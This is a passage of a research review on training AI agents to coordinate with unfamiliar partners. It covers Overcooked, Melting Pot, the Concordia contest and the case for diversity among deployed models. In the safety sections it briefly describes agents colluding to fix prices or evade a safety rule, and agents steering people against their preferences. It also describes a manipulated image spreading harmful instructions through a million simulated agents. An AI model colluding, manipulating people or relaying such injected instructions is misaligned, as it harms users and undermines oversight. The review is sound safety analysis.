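*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) introduces a combination that worked better, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It has two stages:

1. Train several partners separately, each by self-play across generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late checkpoints of each.
2. Freeze six of these partners with their checkpoints, then train a cooperator with them across generated kitchens.

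The cooperator's network has a memory, which summarises the episode so far as a list of numbers, z. Besides choosing actions, the network learns to predict the next state of the game. Training maximises

average return − λ × E[−log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)]

where aₜ is the cooperator's own action, sₜ₊₁ is the next state, and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. If the partner is standing beside a pot with an onion, the next state depends on whether it drops the onion in. To predict that well, z has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

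The first test of CECP was a foraging game where two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. The goal positions varied, and some positions and partners were held out for testing. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed with new goal positions. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

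CECP also did best in Overcooked. In the five original kitchens, which it had not trained in, its average cross-play score was significantly higher than those of the other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi, which were trained separately in each kitchen. In 100 further generated kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed, and CECP again did better than CEC.

Finally, 73 people each played one game with each of six methods, in random order, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, including CEC. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. But the study left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the 2025 study, so it doesn't show whether CECP would beat E3T.

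CECP also used far more training than CEC. Its six partners and the cooperator each trained for three billion steps, or 21 billion in total. CEC's scores were still rising after three billion steps in the 2025 study, so some of CECP's advantage might disappear if CEC trained for as many steps.

Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play scores throughout training, which shows that prediction helped. But the ablation did not add the same task to a CEC agent trained without a population, so it is unclear how much of CECP's lead over CEC came from the partners and how much from prediction.

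CECP produced the best cooperator even though its partners had the lowest measured diversity. Across the original kitchens, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between partners' action choices was 0.299 for CECP, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. The methods differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against diversity.

The cooperator learned to recognise how skilled its partner was. A simple classifier could tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and its accuracy improved during the episode. The same test failed with CEC. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the closer, right-hand pot held one. CECP tended to put its onion in the right-hand pot when its partner was skilled, but to complete the soup in the upper pot when its partner was weak. The researchers caution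 that z captures general skill better than a partner's specific intentions.

### Which choices stay arbitrary

The two studies seem to disagree about whether varied environments are enough, but they can both be right because their games leave different choices to convention. In the original Overcooked, many failures with strangers come from unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* illustrates this with a variant of Cat & Dog in which Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button turns on an odd-numbered light for one animal and an even-numbered light for the other, so Bob can work out the animal from the light's number, whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only the lights that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

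The researchers then tested how much of the problem in Overcooked has the same cause. They trained ten agents by self-play, but periodically paired them all with one another and saved situations from those games. Each agent then continued self-play from the saved situations, so it practised in situations other agents had created without ever training with those agents as partners. The table gives cross-play scores and the gaps between self-play and cross-play scores.

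| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Gap | Cross-play, with saved situations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Practice in unfamiliar situations nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Training in many kitchens probably helps for the same reason, since it also puts an agent in situations that a single self-play run would never reach.

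A large gap remained in Coordination Ring, though, where cooks have to agree whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. Changing the positions of the pots does not settle that choice. CECP's partners had all trained across many kitchens, yet in one corner of Coordination Ring some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Convention matters even more in the foraging game. The agents must choose the same goal, and moving the goals doesn't determine which one. Agents from one run could learn to prefer the upper goal and agents from another the lower one, and either rule would work in every layout as long as both partners follow it. If runs split evenly between two such rules, half of all pairs would fail, which would fit the finding that CEC scores about half as much as CECP. This is only a possible explanation, because the study doesn't report which rules the agents learned.

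The 2025 study contains similar evidence from a harder version of Dual Destination, in which agents could earn the reward on either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones. CEC's score with new partners in the fixed layout fell from 0.931 to 0.404. This was still better than Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251, but varied layouts no longer came close to solving the problem. Changing the layout gives agents no lasting reason to prefer one colour, so agents from separate runs may have formed different habits.

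*OvercookedV2* adds kitchens where cooks cannot avoid such choices. For example, one cook may know the recipe while the other has to infer it from the first cook's behaviour. Practice in more situations was not enough in these kitchens, and existing methods struggled especially when partners had to work out a shared signal during the game.

### Choosing kitchens by difficulty

CEC and CECP pick training kitchens at random, whereas a curriculum chooses them according to what the agent still needs to learn. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) chooses the partner and the kitchen together, because a partner that is easy to work with in one kitchen may be difficult in another.

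The training partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program stores up to 1,000 kitchens in which the agent and that partner earned the lowest returns. It picks the partner with the lowest stored return, then either replays one of that partner's stored kitchens or tries a new one. It is more likely to replay kitchens with low returns and those it hasn't used for a while. The agent learns only from the replayed kitchens, and the program uses the new ones to update the store.

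You et al. generated 6,000 training kitchens and tested their agent in five others. When paired with a human proxy, it scored higher in all five than agents trained with random kitchens or with two curricula based on regret. When twenty people played with the agents, the new agent had the highest average score in four kitchens but not in the hardest, where the cooks most needed to coordinate their movements.

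The regret-based methods also improved when they used low returns instead of regret. You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it does not measure how well the agents coordinate. This conclusion is too broad. True regret does rise when an agent coordinates badly, but calculating it requires the best possible return, which nobody knows during training. These methods therefore used an estimate, and the experiment shows that the estimate worked badly.

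As with MEP's choice of partners, low returns are also an imperfect guide, because the agent can score low in a kitchen where it has nothing left to learn. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method can select combinations that are too hard to learn from. They also note that earlier versions of one agent don't provide a wide range of strategies, so their curriculum varies the kitchens much more than the partners.

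## Policy diversity as a safety aim

Two arguments connect varied policies with safety. The training argument is that an agent trained with varied partners is less likely to do harm when it meets unfamiliar agents. The deployment argument is that a group of deployed agents is less likely to fail all at once if its members differ. A company that trained one agent with a thousand varied partners and then deployed a million copies of it would be acting only on the training argument.

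### Strangers as a safety problem

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for teaching machines to cooperate. A self-driving car, for example, has to know local conventions, read the intentions of a driver trying to cross several lanes, and communicate with another brand's software well enough to travel in a close convoy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) connects this with partner diversity by recommending that agents be trained with a sufficiently diverse set of other players and tested with varied players, including malicious ones.

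A small driving simulation illustrates the danger. One copy of the language model GPT-3.5 learned to make way for an emergency vehicle by moving right, as in the United States, and another learned to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while unmodified models failed in 2.

The training argument has four premises:

1. Agents will have to act with partners they have never met and cannot consult first.
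2. Training with varied partners makes an agent fail less often with such strangers.
3. A good score with test partners means few serious failures in use.
4. An agent that coordinates well will also behave well.

One objection to the first is that language models can talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that if agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. They expect this kind of failure to become rarer as models improve. But agents sometimes have no time to talk, and they first have to notice that there is something to agree on. In Hayler and colleagues' Cat & Dog experiments, models relied on arbitrary signals even when told that their partners were strangers.

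The evidence for the second premise is fairly good in small games, if the training population covers the partners the cooperator later meets and the cooperator learns to tell them apart. A population can score high on diversity without meeting either condition.

### Good averages and rare disasters

Most of the evidence for varied training consists of average returns, which can hide a dangerous worst case. Suppose agent A earns 9 points with 99% of strangers and loses 500 with the other 1%, while agent B earns 3 with everyone. A's average is 3.91, which is higher than B's. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a test with 100 randomly drawn partners has a 37% chance of including none of the 1%. KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to adversaries trained to find its weaknesses.

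Designers can train an agent for the worst case by choosing its partners according to difficulty or regret, but this helps only with the kinds of partner that the search can find. Excluding saboteurs makes sense in training, but a safety test should probably include them, because real saboteurs exist and an agent that cannot succeed with one can still limit the damage.

### Partners with different interests

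In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players receive the same reward, so whatever helps the partner's score also helps the agent's. Most situations outside such games are mixed-motive, meaning that the interests of the people and agents involved overlap only partly.

Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), is a set of games and tests that includes many situations of this kind. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a later version. Each test combines a familiar game with a background population that the agents have never encountered. In a visitor test, one agent joins a group of unfamiliar agents and has to adapt to them. In a resident test, the agents being tested form the majority and an unfamiliar agent joins them.

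To fit in during one cooking test, the visitor has to work out how three cooks divide the job, help where it can and stay out of their way. In another, each of the three cooks tries to do everything alone, so the visitor should recognise that they are not cooperating and work independently too. A visitor that always followed the group's lead, or always worked alone, would fail one of the two tests.

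*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses 26 submissions to a contest based on Melting Pot. It covers 51 test scenarios and marks which of 16 demands each one places on an agent. This breakdown is more useful for safety than a single ranking, because two agents with the same average score can fail in different situations.

### Varied preferences about other people's rewards

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used Melting Pot to test a population whose members differ in how much they care about others. Each member learns from

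own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ

An agent with θ = 0° maximizes only its own reward, and one with θ = 90° maximizes only the others' reward. An agent with a negative angle gains from the others' losses. For the two-player games, the researchers trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. They then froze these agents and trained a new, purely selfish agent as a best response to them.

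In these games, players collect tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet, and their collections determine the rewards. The table gives an agent's reward for pure choices.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and several kinds of mushroom. Some reward only the player who eats them, some reward everyone, and some reward only the other players.

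The next table compares best responses to the varied population with best responses to a population of selfish agents. "Checkpoints" means the training partners included earlier versions, as in Fictitious Co-Play. In each test, the best of the compared agents scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and the table averages these scores over all the tests for a game.

| Game | Varied | Selfish | Varied, with checkpoints | Selfish, with checkpoints |
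|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

Varied preferences gave a small advantage in Stag Hunt and almost none in Externality Mushrooms. With checkpoints, the selfish population produced the better agent in all four games. The averages come from only three training runs, so the small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of a general benefit from varied preferences.

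The agents' behaviour is more informative than their scores. In Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while agents trained with selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, an agent trained the same way with varied partners learned to recognise and exploit cooperators. It tended to defect against them and give way to defectors.

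In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defected against everyone. Madhushani and colleagues explain that the training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so defection was always the best response. The formula shows how varied angles can produce such partners. At 60°, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.87, or about 4.1, while defecting is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. With a defector, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 1.4. If agents consider only the current round, one at 60° cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish one defects whatever its partner does. None of the training partners punishes defection, but several of the test partners do.

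### Skill without good aims

These results count against the premise that good coordination leads to good behaviour. The selfish agent adapted to its partners in both Stag Hunt and Chicken, but whether they benefited depended on the payoffs. Training with varied partners taught it to predict what others would do, but its own reward determined how it used that knowledge. Dafoe and colleagues likewise warn that the skills needed for cooperation are closely related to those needed for coercion.

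One remedy is to change the agent's own reward. The members with high angles learned to cooperate in every game, and Madhushani and colleagues suggest that such preferences might help align agents with human values. But an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. A better agent would give weight to others' rewards and also learn, from varied partners, when to protect itself. Their experiment did not test this combination, because the agent trained with the varied population received only its own reward.

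A harmful partner may also seek an agent's help instead of trying to exploit it. If two agents cooperate smoothly to fix prices or get around a safety rule, they will look successful when scored on their rewards. Hammond and colleagues treat such collusion as a kind of failure separate from conflict and failed coordination. Adding malicious partners to the training population could teach an agent to refuse, but only if refusing is rewarded more than helping. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of help are unacceptable, because a diversity measure doesn't distinguish them from acceptable ones.

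Steering is harder to judge. ConventionPlay and influence-based team steering train an agent to lead its partner towards a better way of playing, which is useful when both want the same thing. But the agent may be wrong about what a person wants. In Distant Tomato, someone who prefers tomato soup loses something if the agent persuades them to make onion soup, even if the score goes up. A designer could limit steering to suggestions that people can easily refuse, and record how often they refuse, but the score alone would not show whether the limit works.

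### Language-model agents among strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. The contest used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text, with a game master describing what happens after each player's action. Agents had to choose a pub with friends, haggle over fruit, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages and compete on a reality show.

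All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even then. They could not retrain it, so they wrote the code around it, such as instructions and a memory. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar players. As in Melting Pot, some tests put one agent among strangers and others put a stranger among copies of the agent. Most, but not all, of the background players were open to cooperation.

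The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline, which gives the concern about steering some empirical support.

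Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents overfitted to those scenarios, and do not treat the low scores as evidence of a limit on what language models can do. The results are also weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2. Because all the entries ran on the same model, the unfamiliar agents differed in their instructions and code but shared any tendencies that came from the model.

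Very few of the experiments from games have been repeated with language models. The Concordia contest, the driving simulation and the Cat & Dog experiments measure how language models behave with unfamiliar agents. None of them compares a model trained with varied partners to one trained without them, as Strouse and colleagues did in Overcooked. They also don't test whether adding weak partners helps, or whether incompatible partners teach more than partners who merely act differently.

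The results from games may not apply to language models. A language model has already learned many human conventions from its training text, so it might need far fewer partners than a network trained from scratch. Or it might default to particular conventions so strongly that training with a few varied partners would not change its behavior. Training a population of language models is expensive, which makes this hard to test.

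### Why deployed agents might fail together

The deployment argument for diversity is that agents built on similar models would share those models' weaknesses, security holes and biases. The most capable models are so expensive to train that only a few companies can build them, so Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many different agents. Among other precautions, they recommend diversifying both the agents and the underlying models, and monitoring agents for correlated behaviour.

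One example of what can go wrong is the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. If many agents use similar strategies and react to the same signal, they may all sell at once, even though each sale may be reasonable by itself.

This argument also has four premises:

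1. Agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same situations.
2. Many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out.
3. Agents built on different models fail in different situations.
4. The benefit of mixing models is greater than the cost.

The first is the least controversial, although copies can still behave differently if they have different instructions or see different things. The second depends on the system. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

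0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99

and the chance that at least one fails is 2% minus that figure.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 1.49% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1% | 1% |

If one agent can take over from the other or catch its mistakes, only the middle column matters, and making the failures independent cuts the risk by a factor of 100. But if one failure is enough to do the damage, the last column matters, and independence nearly doubles the risk. For example, an attacker needs to fool only one of two agents that guard copies of the same secret.

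One agent's error can also spread through a system of connected agents and cause growing harm, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes as a cascading failure. This can happen even when the agents share no common flaw, if each trusts what it receives.

A mix of models could still slow some cascades. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image set off harmful instructions that spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. If the image works on only one model, agents that use other models would stop it, but mixing models would not help if the image works on all of them. The attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs, which is a discouraging precedent.

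### How alike language models are

Whether different models fail in different situations has to be checked on existing language models. The largest study of their similarity, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), compares what they write. It gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and reported detailed results for 25 of them. It collected 50 answers per model to each request, converted the answers into embeddings and measured the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

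When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

These figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and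 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat themselves two or three times as much as the shared request would explain, which is much less than the original comparison suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models compared time to a river. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, and neither study collected a usable set of human answers, so it is unclear whether models are less varied than people.

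Schaeffer and colleagues tried the simple approach of asking for variety, using prompts that requested originality or told the model to avoid what other models would say. The answers' embeddings spread out a lot, and with the strongest prompts the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant.

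Neither study measures shared failures, which are the concern of the deployment argument. Whether two models write alike, for example by both calling time a river, doesn't determine whether they have the same security holes or make the same mistakes. A more direct test would give both models the same difficult tasks. If each model fails 10% of the tasks and the failures are independent, both would fail on about 1%. If both fail on the same 6% of tasks, most of the apparent protection from using two models is gone.

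There is some evidence that models differ in socially important ways. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents played a repeated social dilemma and later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups built on Claude cooperated 80–90% of the time, while groups built on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined, and groups built on Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time. A mixed group would therefore be varied, but partly because some of its members would be less cooperative.

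### When variety within a team pays

Even if different models do fail separately, mixing them has a cost. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out when a team earns more because its members act differently. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer rule turns the task scores into the team's reward. The gain from variety is

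ΔR = best reward of a varied team − best reward of a team whose members all divide their effort in the same way

The table gives the result for two agents and two tasks.

| Score for a task | Team's reward | Identical agents | Varied agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest task score | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Largest effort | Average task score | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Average effort | Lowest task score | ½ | ½ | 0 |
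| Smallest effort | Lowest task score | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Largest effort | Highest task score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, both tasks must be done, and each needs one fully committed agent. Varied agents take one task each and score 1 on both, while identical agents have to split their effort, so each task gets ½ at most. In the bottom row, one completed task is enough, so both agents can go to the same one.

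More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that variety brings no gain if the inner rule favours spreading effort evenly over the agents. Variety does help if the inner rule strictly favours concentrating effort and the outer rule rewards progress on every task, unless the best plan for an identical team is to put everyone on one task. These results assume that agents can divide their effort freely. If each agent must choose a single task, variety also helps in the third row, because two identical agents would leave one task undone. In a simple effort game, the gains of teams trained by reinforcement learning matched the predictions. In simulated navigation and tag, the theory correctly predicted which reward rules would favour variety.

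When policy diversity brings no gain, it has only drawbacks. Agents with separate networks learn less from one another's experience, so they need more training, and they may be harder to coordinate.

The gain depends on differences in behaviour, which don't require different networks. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical networks observe each other, the agents learned to divide the work, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. A designer can get all the benefits of specialisation from copies of a single model, but those copies would still share its flaws. The team's ordinary reward gives the designer no reason to add the kind of variety that protects against joint failure, so that protection has to be a separate goal with its own tests.

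Mixing models also makes agents more likely to be unfamiliar with one another, which is the problem the training argument is meant to solve. In the driving simulation, the more varied pair was the one that failed in 31 of 40 scenes. Supporters of the deployment argument can reply that agents may differ internally and still follow the same rules when they interact, as cars from different manufacturers all keep to the same side of the road. Hammond and colleagues suggest shared communication protocols and designed conventions for cases where agents could otherwise fail to coordinate. But if every agent depends on one protocol, a flaw in it can make them all fail together, even if their models are different.
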